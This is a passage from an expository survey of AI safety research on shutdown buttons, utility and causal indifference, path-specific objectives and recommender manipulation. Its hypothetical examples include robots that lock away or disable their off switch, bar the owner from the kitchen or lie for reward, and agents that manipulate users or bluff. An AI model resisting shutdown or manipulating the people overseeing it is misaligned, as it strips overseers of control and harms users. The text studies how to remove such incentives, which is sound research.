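where both expectations take into account what the agent has observed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent makes its decision in two copies. One copy affects the world only through X and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the agent has the incentive.

If the coffee robot gets nothing for being shut down, its best action is to lock the button in the cupboard. It then makes 9 cups unless the button is pressed, which has a 0.1 chance, so it averages 8.1. If it spent the same time on the cupboard but the button behaved as if the robot had worked normally, the chance of a press would be 0.5 and the average would fall to 4.5. The robot therefore has an incentive to control the button. With the compensating term, its best action is to work normally, which is worth 10 whatever the chance of a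 press, so it no longer has that incentive.

Everitt and colleagues prove that one can often rule out an instrumental control incentive from the diagram alone. A diagram allows such an incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility through X. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d equals X, and if no path leads from X to the utility, then changing X does not affect the utility. When a path through X does exist, one can produce the incentive by choosing functions that make each variable on the path copy the one before it.

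In the shutdown diagram, the path from the first action to the utility passes through the button. The compensating term leaves that path in place and makes the amounts along it cancel, so an error in either amount can restore the incentive. An agent that calculates as though the path did not exist doesn't need the amounts to cancel.

An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the lecturer cannot influence it and so has no incentive to control it. An older definition counted everything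 an agent would gain from controlling, whether or not it could, so a chess program always had an "incentive" to control whether its opponent resigned immediately.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use the same path test to identify what an agent can do on purpose. Roughly, they count an outcome as intended if the agent would find some other action just as good, if that action were guaranteed to bring about the outcome too. In one of their examples, a robot resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. It resists intentionally, since it wouldn't resist if it were sure to stay on anyway.

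The designer of a shutdown button wants the agent's actions to depend on whether the button is pressed, which Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive. The agent should also gain nothing by changing the button.

The test shows whether an incentive exists but not how strong it is, and the designer must know the causal relationships to use it. It also ignores side effects, so an agent can do great damage to a variable it has no incentive to control. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, warns that removing the incentive helps only if the variable can withstand unintended influence, and he considers it an open question when it can. Finally, the theorem covers only a single decision. In the explainer with the two copies, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that learns from a critic's scores can behave as if it were trying to control its surroundings, even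 though the single-decision test finds no incentive.

### What would have happened under another policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two ways of cutting an agent's influence out of its reward, both for the robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. With no correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband, for the following reason:

| Policy at the door | Expected penalty at the door | Expected reward at the bar | Total per guest |
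|---|---|---|---|
| Go by looks | 1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 |
| Give everyone a wristband | 1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 |

If the robot judges age by looks, it misjudges one guest in three. Humans check one guest in a hundred, so it incurs the penalty of 1 for one guest in 300. Half of the guests end up with a wristband, and each of them earns the robot a reward of 1 at the bar. If it gives everyone a wristband, it misjudges the half who are under age. Humans catch one in a hundred of those, and for each one caught the robot incurs the penalty and loses the sale. The other 199 guests in 200 keep their wristbands and buy a drink. The robot therefore nearly doubles its reward by making the wristbands useless as a sign of whom to serve.

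The first remedy, the policy counterfactual, rewards the robot according to what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke choose the default of asking every guest for ID. Under this default, only adults would get a wristband, so "this guest would have had a wristband" is equivalent to "this guest is an adult", and the robot can't change a guest's age. More generally, the agent uses its observations to estimate the initial state, then calculates how likely the event would have been if it had followed the default policy from there.

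The robot never has to follow the default, which would be a poor policy because the robot loses 1 for each guest it asks for ID. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone who would have had a wristband under the default and loses 1 for serving anyone else. Giving a wristband to a guest who looks under age now brings no later reward and raises the expected penalty from 1/300 to 2/300. The robot therefore gives wristbands and drinks to the guests it believes to be adults. It still doesn't ask for ID, because checking a guest who looks old enough would lose it 1 and gain it at most 2/3 at the bar.

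This method works badly for an off switch. The corresponding event would be "the owner would have pressed the button if the robot had worked normally", and a robot rewarded according to that event responds to a hypothetical press. If the owner really presses the button, but the robot calculates that she would not have done so if it had worked normally, it keeps running. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that the method does not suit cases in which people should use the event to control the agent.

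The second remedy, the causal counterfactual, still uses a real event to determine the reward. The robot now gains 1 for serving an adult whom a human has checked, loses 1 for serving a checked minor, and gets nothing for unchecked guests. The human checkers correct every mistake, so a checked guest's wristband is accurate whatever the robot did at the door, and the robot gains nothing by handing out more wristbands. A check that finds no mistake leaves no trace, so the robot usually cannot tell which guests were checked. It has to treat each wristband as though a human had confirmed it, so it serves anyone wearing one.

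### Causal indifference

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) applies the same technique to the button. A die that the agent cannot see triggers, with a tiny probability ε, a hidden mechanism that holds the button up and, with the same probability, one that forces it down. Otherwise the button works as usual. The agent receives U_N only if the mechanism holds the button up and U_S only if the mechanism forces it down. In both cases, pushing on the button or guarding it makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either. But it cannot tell a forced press from a real one, so it responds to every press by maximising U_S.

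Nobody has to build the die, because it only imitates an intervention. Carey and Everitt write the objective directly and call it causal indifference. The agent picks the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(not-Press)] + E[U_S | do(Press)]

This is one case of a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. Here the agent ignores the path from its first action to the button.

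In the coin example, the agent gets 10 under U_N for heads and 0 for tails:

| First action | E[U_N given not-Press] | E[U_N given do(not-Press)] |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 5 |

With the arm in place, conditioning on an unpressed button excludes every world in which the coin landed tails, while intervening to keep the button unpressed includes them. In those worlds, which make up half the total, the arm swings, the intervention keeps the button up, and the agent gets 0. The arm does not help in the other half of the objective, since the agent shuts down after do(Press) with or without it. If building the arm reduces the agent's utility even slightly, the agent won't build it.

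Carey and Everitt draw one diagram for both methods, in which the first action does not influence the button. For the 2015 formula, that diagram is accurate only when nothing affects both the button and the utility. It is therefore inaccurate when the arm is in place, because the coin then affects both.

Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to keep its machines stoppable, as in the example of the building site, where machines without a stop function keep going after a press:

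| Software | U_N after do(not-Press) | U_S after do(Press) | Value under the 2015 formula | Value under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Without one | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −900 |

Unlike the 2015 formula, causal indifference does not refund the damage done after a press, so the agent writes the stop function.

But now the size of U_S matters. If runaway machines lowered U_S by only half a point, the agent would leave the stop function out, because it would score 99.5 without it and 99 with it. If they lowered U_S by a million points, an inspection that made the stop function 0.2 percentage points more reliable would be worth 2,000 points, far more than the whole building, and the agent might do little except inspect, which is the obsessive checking that Soares and colleagues feared.

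The designers have to choose how much weight each half gets, as well as the size of U_S. Taylor's version includes a weight q for the U_N half. If q is close to 1, the agent hardly prepares for a press and behaves much like a utility-indifferent one. If q equals the true chance that nobody presses the button, the agent prepares for a press in proportion to how likely one is. If q is one half, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed, even if the true chance of a press is one in a million.

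The robot's behavior depends on where in the diagram the designer intervenes. Suppose again that the coffee robot can gain a tenth of a cup by taking its button apart for the wiring, the case in which earlier formulas failed. If do(Press) means that the owner asks for a shutdown, a robot that has removed the wiring never receives the request, keeps running and incurs the full penalty under U_S. If do(Press) means that the signal reaches the robot's processor, the calculation assumes the signal arrives even without the wiring, so the robot takes the button apart.

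### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent with no incentive over the button may still leave people worse off, so Carey and Everitt set a standard for its behaviour. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when the user does. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

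- **Obedience:** the agent is certain to shut down after do(Press).
- **Vigilance:** the person presses the button whenever, given what they can observe, they would do better with the agent shut down.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down gives the person an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the person's expected utility is not negative. Whenever the person would do better with the agent off, a vigilant person presses the button and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, letting the agent run is at least as good as stopping it. The person therefore does at least as well overall as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always shutting down is at least 0. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that switching it off would be a disaster, and then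 a vigilant person would have no reason to press the button.

Because the first condition uses an intervention, it requires obedience even for presses that never happen. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what the user really wants. But if the user changes their mind and simply wants it to obey, the user's expected utility drops to −1, whereas shutdown would have given 0. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for the agent to do at least as well as shutdown after any such change of mind, provided the change does not make the user less vigilant.

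The standard permits some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power would pass if the benefit outweighed the harm.

Propositions 16 and 17 give conditions under which the two kinds of indifference meet the standard. In both, U_S is 0 if the agent shuts down and −k if it does not, for some large enough k.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
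|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The person stays vigilant after every first action that is best for U_N given not-Press | The person stays vigilant under the optimal policies, for every large enough k |
| Ability to obey | The agent can still obey after every such first action | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Chance of a press | Above 0 and below 1, whatever the agent does | No condition |
| Caution | Holds for every policy | Holds for the optimal policies, for every large enough k |
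| Result | The agent obeys every press that actually occurs | The agent obeys after do(Press), so it meets the full standard |

The second row makes the largest difference in practice. On the building site, the best first action for U_N is to leave out the stop function, after which the agent cannot obey, so Proposition 16 does not apply. Proposition 17 requires only that somebody could write a stop function. The penalty for a disobedient policy is k times the probability that it fails to stop. Disobedience can gain only a limited amount of U_N, so it is a net loss when k is large enough.

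The first row lists much the same assumption for both methods, that an agent that gains nothing by influencing the button will leave the person able to judge when to press it. Neither proposition proves this, and Carey and Everitt call it a bridging assumption.

### An obedient agent and an uninformed person

That assumption fails in a counterexample of Carey and Everitt's. The person would prefer a shutdown half the time and, unless manipulated, presses the button in exactly those cases. The agent can get a little extra reward, unrelated to the button, by manipulating the person, and both kinds of indifferent agent do. The agent obeys every instruction it receives, but the manipulated person sometimes fails to press the button when they should, so their expected utility is −1/4, worse than the 0 they would get from a shutdown.

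The agent has no reason to keep the person informed either. The coffee robot treats the button's state as already fixed, so it gains nothing by warning its owner of a fire unless U_N happens to include fire damage. It would lie to gain a tenth of a cup of coffee, though not to avoid a button press.

Carey and Everitt suggest several ways to support vigilance, including AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and agents trained to explain the consequences of their own plans. They also propose an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward subject to all three conditions and finds a policy that satisfies them whenever one exists. But they point out that vigilance and caution are defined by the person's true utility. Anyone who could specify that utility could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less need for a button.

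Taylor describes two more failures, which come from the intervention itself. The first is that the agent accepts bad bets. Under do(not-Press), it treats the state of the button as unrelated to whether the owner tried to press it. Suppose the owner pushes the button half the time, and someone offers the robot a bet in which it gains one cup if she pushes the button and it stays up, and loses half a cup if she doesn't push it. The robot values this bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of a cup, and accepts. But a working button always goes down when she pushes it, so the robot can never win.

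The second failure is more serious. If people push a button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the agent in some other way, such as with bombs in Taylor's example. An agent that plans for do(not-Press) plans for this reaction. Suppose the owner reaches for the button half the time, finds it stuck and unplugs the robot before it has made any coffee. Working normally is then worth 5 cups. If the robot can bar her from the kitchen by giving up one cup, that is worth 9, so it bars her. The 2015 formula gets this case right because it averages over worlds in which nobody pressed a working button. In those worlds the owner did not want to press it, so working normally is worth 10 cups and barring the door is worth 9.

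Taylor traces both problems to the agent's planning for rare worlds in which the button no longer reflects people's intentions, while ignoring the worlds that hold nearly all of the real probability. She would prefer a form of indifference without such an intervention, but is unsure whether one exists.

### Whether the switching problem is solved

Some participants in online discussions argue that the narrow problem of switching an agent from one goal to another at any moment, without giving it a stake in the switch, is already solved. Their proposal calculates the compensation when the button is pressed, based on the situation at that moment, much as Holtman does. The agent then cannot gain by hurrying or delaying the press, or by tying it to bad news. The designers can write this calculation into the utility function in advance, so the button itself does not need to calculate anything.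 Most of this is right for the narrow problem, provided the agent maximises a written utility function and values both goals correctly.

One reply is that Soares and colleagues asked for more than indifference to the switch. Defenders of the solution accept that the compensated agent does not prepare for the second goal. The robot would not take even one second to place its trolley so that it is ready for either job, because the compensation makes up for any delay. For the same reason, it does not object to machines that nobody can redirect. An agent with causal indifference does prepare, but this approach has Taylor's two problems.

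Her second problem can also affect the compensation, which depends on what the robot would have earned by carrying on with its normal goal after the press. If the owner would unplug a robot that ignored her, it would have earned nothing, so a press leaves it with 0. Working normally is then worth 5 and locking the button away is worth 8.1, the same as for a robot with no compensation. The designers could base the compensation on an imaginary owner who presses the button and then doesn't mind when the robot carries on. But a robot compensated this way would also accept bets that pay out only in the imaginary owner's kitchen.

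## Path-specific objectives: calculation and experiments

A shutdown button has two positions, and its designers know what the agent should do in each. Most other things an agent might manipulate are harder to specify. For example, a news app can get more clicks by making its readers angrier, but nobody has a formula for how angry a reader should be. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method that covers such cases. The agent scores each action as if it would not affect people's opinions.

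### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the agent's surroundings into two parts. The delicate state, Z, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The robust state, S, is everything else, and the agent may use it freely. For the news app, readers' opinions are delicate, while the bandwidth its videos use is robust because the company knows what bandwidth costs.

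A reward can be hard to write or use for several reasons. There may be no right ranking of political opinions, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine. Designers may feel sure that some outcomes are better than others but be unable to describe them. The law may forbid the reward, for example if it would encourage an agent to move the market price of an asset. If Z is the machinery that delivers the reward, a penalty for tampering is easy to write, but an agent that has tampered with the machinery may never receive the penalty. Designers may also want to keep jobs separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

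Leaving Z out of the reward does not remove the agent's incentive to change Z. An agent rewarded only for clicks still gains by changing people's opinions, because opinions affect what people click on.

### Scoring an action

To score an action a, the designer needs a causal model, a default action ā, and a policy π for the agent's later actions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw the random inputs for one run of the model, such as which readers log in and when.
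2. Run the model with ā as the first action and record the course of the delicate state, Z_ā.
3. Run the model again with a as the first action and the same random inputs, but replace the delicate state with its recorded value at every step. The robust state and the rewards respond to a in the normal way.
4. Add up the rewards from the second run.

The action's score is the average over many draws:

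score(a) = E[G(a, Z_ā)]

Here G(a, Z_ā) is the return if the agent takes a and then follows π, while the delicate state evolves as it would have after ā. Strictly, a path-specific objective also subtracts the return the agent would get from ā, but that amount is the same for every a, so it does not change the ranking of actions.

A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a forum post by Armstrong and Gorman (2021), gives a simple numerical example. A website suggests five posts in a row. The user clicks on a cat post half the time and on a panda post 40% of the time, and otherwise leaves the site. But a user who clicks on one panda post becomes an enthusiast and clicks on every panda post that follows. Let Z be the user's opinion of pandas, and suppose it would not change by default.

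| Posts | Expected clicks in reality | Expected clicks with Z held at its default |
|---|---|---|
| Five cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

In reality, four users in ten click on the first panda and then on all the others, for an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks. If opinions stayed as they were, six in ten of the remaining users would drop out at each panda, and the average would be 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66 clicks. An ordinary agent therefore shows pandas, while an agent with the path-specific objective shows cats.

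A short proof shows that this agent has no incentive to control Z. Replacing Z with its recorded course has the same effect as deleting arrows from the causal diagram. From the moment of the decision, no arrow runs into the delicate state from the agent's actions or from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state must be deleted because the agent could otherwise change opinions indirectly, perhaps by getting people to spend more hours on the site. No path then leads from the action to Z, so by the graphical test the agent has no control incentive over Z.

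Farquhar and colleagues keep the arrows that lead out of Z, so the agent still takes people's tastes into account and adapts when those tastes change for other reasons.

### Three baselines

The recorded course of the delicate state is called the baseline, and a designer has some freedom in choosing it. It must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because that would bring the incentive back. In the extreme case, where the baseline is whatever the agent's actions actually cause, the result is the ordinary objective. The baseline should also not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply.

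Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines:

| Baseline | Assumed course of the delicate state | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | What would happen if a trusted policy made the decisions | How the whole system would respond to that policy |
| Assumed drift | A fixed rule for how the state changes from one step to the next | How the state tends to change naturally |
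| Frozen value | Its value when the agent decides | The current value, and that it will not change much |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice. It resembles the default policy that Armstrong and O'Rourke gave their wristband robot, except that the trusted policy determines only the delicate part of the world. It is also the most demanding, since the designer must be able to simulate the people as well as the agent. Freezing the value requires only a measurement. Its drawback is that the agent plans as if people never change, so a language tutor that froze its pupil's vocabulary would plan beginner lessons for the whole year. This matters more the further ahead the agent plans.

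### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues first test the method on a problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it always arrives too late and gets only a small reward. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
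|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The person's position is the delicate state, and the baseline freezes it at its current value. While the person stands on the short path, the agent calculates as though they will stay there whatever it does. In that calculation, barging would not clear the path, so the long path is best.

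To check the results, Farquhar and colleagues also score each agent with a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging. A designer could have used that penalty from the start in such a simple problem, but the method is meant for problems in which nobody can write such a penalty.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
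| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path, or the short one if the person has fallen in | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gives up nine tenths of the reward. This is intended, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about.

The clumsy agent in the last row earns more than the careful one only because of its accidents. The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 corresponds to pushing the person in on about one run in twenty. Once the person is in the water, the frozen value is "in the river", so the agent takes the short path and collects 10. An agent that always took the long path would incur the same penalty and collect only 1. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, since their agent responds to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them. But because the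 objective removes the motive to influence the person's position in either direction, it also gives the agent no reason to pull the person out.

### A simulated recommender

The larger experiment uses a simulation of content recommendation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users, and a small neural network picks an article for each. The network gets a reward of 1 for every click. Users who click become more loyal, which makes them more likely to be drawn again. All users become slightly more interested in what they have just seen.

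Two processes train the networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve the network's predictions of what users will click on. Every ten steps, the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This second process favours networks whose users have become easier to predict, so by default the simulation drifts towards a loyal audience with narrow tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust because they think a service may earn loyalty by being good but should not try to change what people like. They change only the score used to select which networks survive, calculating it as though users' preferences had followed the baseline. The frozen baseline uses the preferences from the start of the run. The trusted policy recommends articles at random. Under the drift rule, each user's preference for their favourite type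 of article grows slightly stronger at every step.

In this simulation, over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts. The trusted policy, the principled baseline, did only slightly better than the two crude ones. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed about as fast as before. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

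Preferences still drifted, however, even when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the networks with a policy that recommended articles at random, because users in this simulation grow fonder of anything they see. A good recommender increases the drift by repeatedly showing people their favourite topics. An older remedy, which keeps moving the networks between groups of users, at first slowed learning and therefore the drift. Later it made the networks more accurate, so preferences ended up further from where they had started.

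The experiment separates drift caused by selecting networks for the changes they made in their users from drift caused by recommending well. The path-specific objective removed most or all of the first kind but could not reduce the second. We can't tell from the simulation how large each would be among real people, because it assumes how fast their tastes change.

### Changing people without a motive

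Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if it is unlikely to be harmed by an agent that has no incentive to influence it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They also give the example of a program that makes users type a confirmation before deleting their work, which protects against accidents but not attackers. Path-specific objectives suit systems that can withstand accidents but not attacks, because they remove the agent's incentive to attack.

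The panda example shows what happens without stability. Suppose that 60% of users, instead of 40%, click on their first panda. With opinions held at their default, five pandas are now worth 1.38 clicks and five cats are still worth 0.97. The agent shows pandas because users already like them, and this turns most users into enthusiasts, even though the change in their opinions adds nothing to the value it calculates. This hardly matters with pandas, but Farquhar and colleagues describe the same pattern in politics, where the content that most interests users, given their present views, may also radicalise them.

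A single example of ordinary behaviour doing harm shows that a state is unstable. Nobody has a comparable way to prove stability, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a matter of degree that depends on the circumstances. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for reward machinery that designers can isolate, and for political opinions, which already withstand pressure from many sides. The assumption is more doubtful for opinions, because a single recommender can push millions of people the same way, whereas rival campaigners pull voters in different directions.

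In his thesis, Carey gives this kind of influence a formal definition. Choose a baseline policy π̄, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if every optimal policy π makes

E[δ(W_π, W_π̄)] > c

where W_π is the value that W takes under π. In other words, an agent cannot do its job as well as possible without moving W some distance from where the baseline policy would have left it. It makes no difference whether moving W helps the agent.

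The graphical test for an impact incentive is correspondingly easier to meet. A diagram allows this incentive if the agent's decision leads to both W and a utility, even by separate paths. The posts on a website affect its users' opinions, and they also affect the number of clicks through the users' existing tastes. A path-specific objective removes opinions from the calculation of clicks, but both paths remain, so an impact incentive is still possible.

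Designers could instead subtract a penalty proportional to δ from the reward, which researchers call an impact measure. This limits the influence directly, but it also gives the agent a new control incentive, because it gains by keeping users' opinions at the baseline. Whether that is good depends on what people want. Carey points out that users may discover new interests for themselves, and a path-specific agent has no reason to interfere. But if political groups are flooding a site with extremist videos, and its designers are confident about what they want to prevent, they may prefer an agent that actively resists the change, which a path-specific agent would not do.

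Carey also warns that whether something counts as a motive or a side effect can depend on how someone draws the diagram. If the diagram treats the whole of a program that picks actions using a critic's estimates as the agent, the program has a control incentive over the next state of the world. If the diagram treats only the part that picks the action as the agent, the same influence becomes a side effect, but any harm it does may be just as finely tuned to the program's goal.

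### What experiments cannot measure

An action's score depends on two runs of the same events, one with the default action and one with the action being evaluated. Outside a simulation, each person lives through only one of these runs.

Suppose a recommender can greet users with a quiz or, by default, with a news story. Experiments show that half of users stay for the evening after either one. Users who stay become keen on politics, which is the delicate state, and users who leave do not. The recommender gets a reward of 1 for each user who stays and is keen on politics. The quiz's score is the fraction of users who would stay after the quiz and would also have become keen on politics after the news story. If the same half of users would stay in both cases, the score is 0.5. If the quiz keeps exactly the users whom the news story would have lost, the score is 0. No experiment can distinguish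 these two cases, because nobody can see both the quiz first and the news story first on the same evening.

Farquhar and colleagues trace the problem to variables like staying for the evening. The agent's action affects such a variable, which then affects the reward both through the delicate state and by other routes. The calculation needs the variable's value under one action for the route through the delicate state, and its value under another action for the other routes. They cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect when the diagram contains such a variable. Experiments are enough when there is a single time step, because there is no such variable, but with more than one step the robust state itself is one.

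A simulator solves this because it includes the users as well as the agent. It can reset every user to the start of the evening and rerun the evening with the same random inputs but the other action. The result is exact for the simulated users, but its accuracy for real users depends on how well the simulation matches them.

Designers without a simulator have to make assumptions. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who infer users' hidden opinions from gradual changes in their behaviour over long periods, and can then estimate what the users would have clicked on if their opinions had not changed. He adds that impact measures have a similar problem, but a designer can avoid it by comparing how common each opinion is under two policies, without estimating what any individual would have thought.

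The commenter with the pandas doubts that a real recommender could measure opinions this finely. A single user's clicks are weak evidence of what they thought before the last post, so companies pool the clicks of many similar users. Pooling makes it hard to separate the opinions people arrived with from those they acquired on the site. A company could learn from only the first post that each user sees, but it would have to discard most of its data.

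Farquhar and colleagues point out that a bad estimate of the baseline can make the agent's choices worse but can't restore the incentive, because there is still no path from the action to the delicate state. With a compensating term, a bad estimate could restore the incentive.

### Variables that change together

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the incentive can come back in another way. The designer still has to predict the reward from the delicate state and everything else, and an agent that learns these predictions from data may learn the wrong ones.

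The example comes from mobile games, where a company can sell its more expensive weapons by matching new players against strong opponents who carry them. A longsword and a far more expensive mace are equally good, and a new player knows this at the outset. After losing to strong opponents with maces, the player blames the difference in weapons and buys a mace. To stop the matching system from exploiting players this way, its designers have it predict purchases as though the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

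This works if the two matches differ only in the ranking. But a player who loses to an opponent with a mace also learns how to use a mace.

| Match | Player's ranking | Player's skill | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a longsword | Weapons equal | Sword | Longsword |
| Against a mace | Mace better | Mace | Mace |
| Against a mace, with the ranking held at its original value | Weapons equal | Mace | Never observed |

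The system has to predict the last row, but its data contain no such case, and two rules fit every match it has seen. It may have learned that players buy the weapon they rank highest, in which case it predicts a longsword and has no reason to manipulate anyone. Or it may have learned that players buy the weapon they know how to use, in which case it predicts a mace and keeps matching beginners against maces, just as it would under its original objective.

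More data helps only up to a point, because players who learn to use a mace without coming to prefer it are rare and probably unlike most players. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful a weapon is and buys the mace for its looks. A system that relied on such cases would treat all its customers like that artist.

In the comments on the post, the researchers who designed the recommender that Armstrong and Gorman started from accepted much of this. They agreed that an agent may influence a variable it has no incentive to control, especially when the variable is correlated with the reward, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to the incentive's name to mark the difference. The reply in defense of the post was that an agent can also learn to behave as though it were deliberately manipulating the variable, in which case the method has not done what its designers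 intended.

That reply seems right for any system that learns its predictions from data that manipulation produced. The proof of no incentive assumes that the model correctly separates the effects of ranking from those of skill, which a learned predictor may not do, even though a simulator with the right equations does. The designers could declare skill delicate as well, but then the system would get no credit for matches that teach people to play.

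Someone has to make choices like this for every variable. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a moral question.

### Influence that people want

A path-specific objective removes helpful influence along with harmful influence. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) measured how much is lost as a result in two small games. In both, a trained player sends a signal to another player, who responds with a fixed strategy. The path-specific objective removes the arrow from the signal to the other player's decision in the game's causal diagram.

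In the war game, the trained player is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. It earns 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 for making the move that suits its strength, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The opponent attacks whenever the player retreats. A weak player earns 2 by defending, because the opponent mistakes it for a strong one, but only 1 by retreating. Over all games, bluffing when weak earns an average of 2.9, while playing honestly earns 2.8. Without the arrow, the player can no longer gain by influencing the attack, so it learns the honest strategy of choosing the move that suits its strength.

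In the other game, the trained player sees a hidden number and the opponent has to guess it. The trained player usually earns a reward if the guess is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong guess. Every reward depends on influencing the opponent, so when the arrow representing that influence is removed, all strategies score equally well and the player learns nothing, not even to report the number truthfully.

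Sahbane and colleagues compare this with a shield, a program that checks each candidate strategy for deception and lets the player adopt it only if it passes. The shielded player learned the best honest strategy in both games. But the shield needs a safe strategy to start from and a check of every possible situation, which is feasible in games with one move and a handful of numbers. It also needs a definition of deception, so the designer must specify which influence is bad. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases in which nobody can do that.

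The choice therefore depends on how much of the agent's usefulness comes from changing people. A recommender can be useful by finding articles that suit people's existing tastes, but a teacher or doctor who gained nothing from changing what people know or do would have little reason to do the job.

### Other agents, and a cut in time

Both the proof and the experiments model people as part of the environment, with fixed rules for how they respond. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises causal influence diagrams in general on these grounds. Standard diagrams describe a single agent whose utility does not depend on the decisions of others. The paper's counterexample adds a second mouse to a familiar puzzle about a mouse looking for cheese, so that neither mouse's strategy makes sense without a theory of what the other is thinking. Multi-agent diagrams exist, but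 they add assumptions about how the agents reason.

The criticism matters for recommenders because article writers respond to a site's policy. If the policy is to show whatever suits readers' existing tastes, writers will learn to produce more of it, and readers' tastes may shift as a result. Carey accepts the general point that when other players can observe an agent's policy and adapt to it, policies can influence each other along routes the diagram does not show. An incentive may then exist where the single-agent test rules it out. He leaves the full analysis to later work.

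*MONA* (2025) applies the same graphical test to myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method that needs no list of delicate variables. A MONA agent chooses each action to increase that step's reward and an approval score for the action, ignoring the rewards of later steps. It therefore has a control incentive only over the present step's state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one over every state and reward from the present step onwards.

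Such an agent would have no reason to make a reader angrier today to get more clicks tomorrow, and nobody would have to simulate how the reader's opinions would otherwise have developed. However, any long-term benefit has to come through the approval score. The cut also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself within a single step.

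## Training setups that remove the incentive to change preferences or rewards

A designer can calculate a path-specific score only in a simulator, because the calculation requires running the same events twice. With real people, the designer can still control where an agent's feedback comes from and how many later rewards count towards each action. Some training methods use one or both of these controls so that an agent gains nothing by changing its users' preferences or its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues show that several of these methods fit their framework. They point out that the methods depend on the delicate state being stable, which earlier work had not acknowledged.

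### Frozen preference models

A preference model is a learned function that predicts how people would rate an agent's output. To freeze one, developers collect ratings, fit the model and stop updating it before they train the agent. The agent then learns to produce whatever the model rates highly. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use an envelope to explain why the timing matters. If an agent has to maximise the reward written on a note that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot affect the note, but if the reward is whatever note will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write the note itself.

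If the agent's reward comes from a frozen model of people's preferences, the agent can't affect its reward by changing those preferences. Suppose one click on a panda post turns a website's user into a panda enthusiast. A model fitted to new users still rates a panda post below a cat post, however many pandas the user has already seen, so the agent shows cats. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, proposes a recommender of this kind, whose reward is the number of clicks predicted from users' original opinions rather than their actual clicks.

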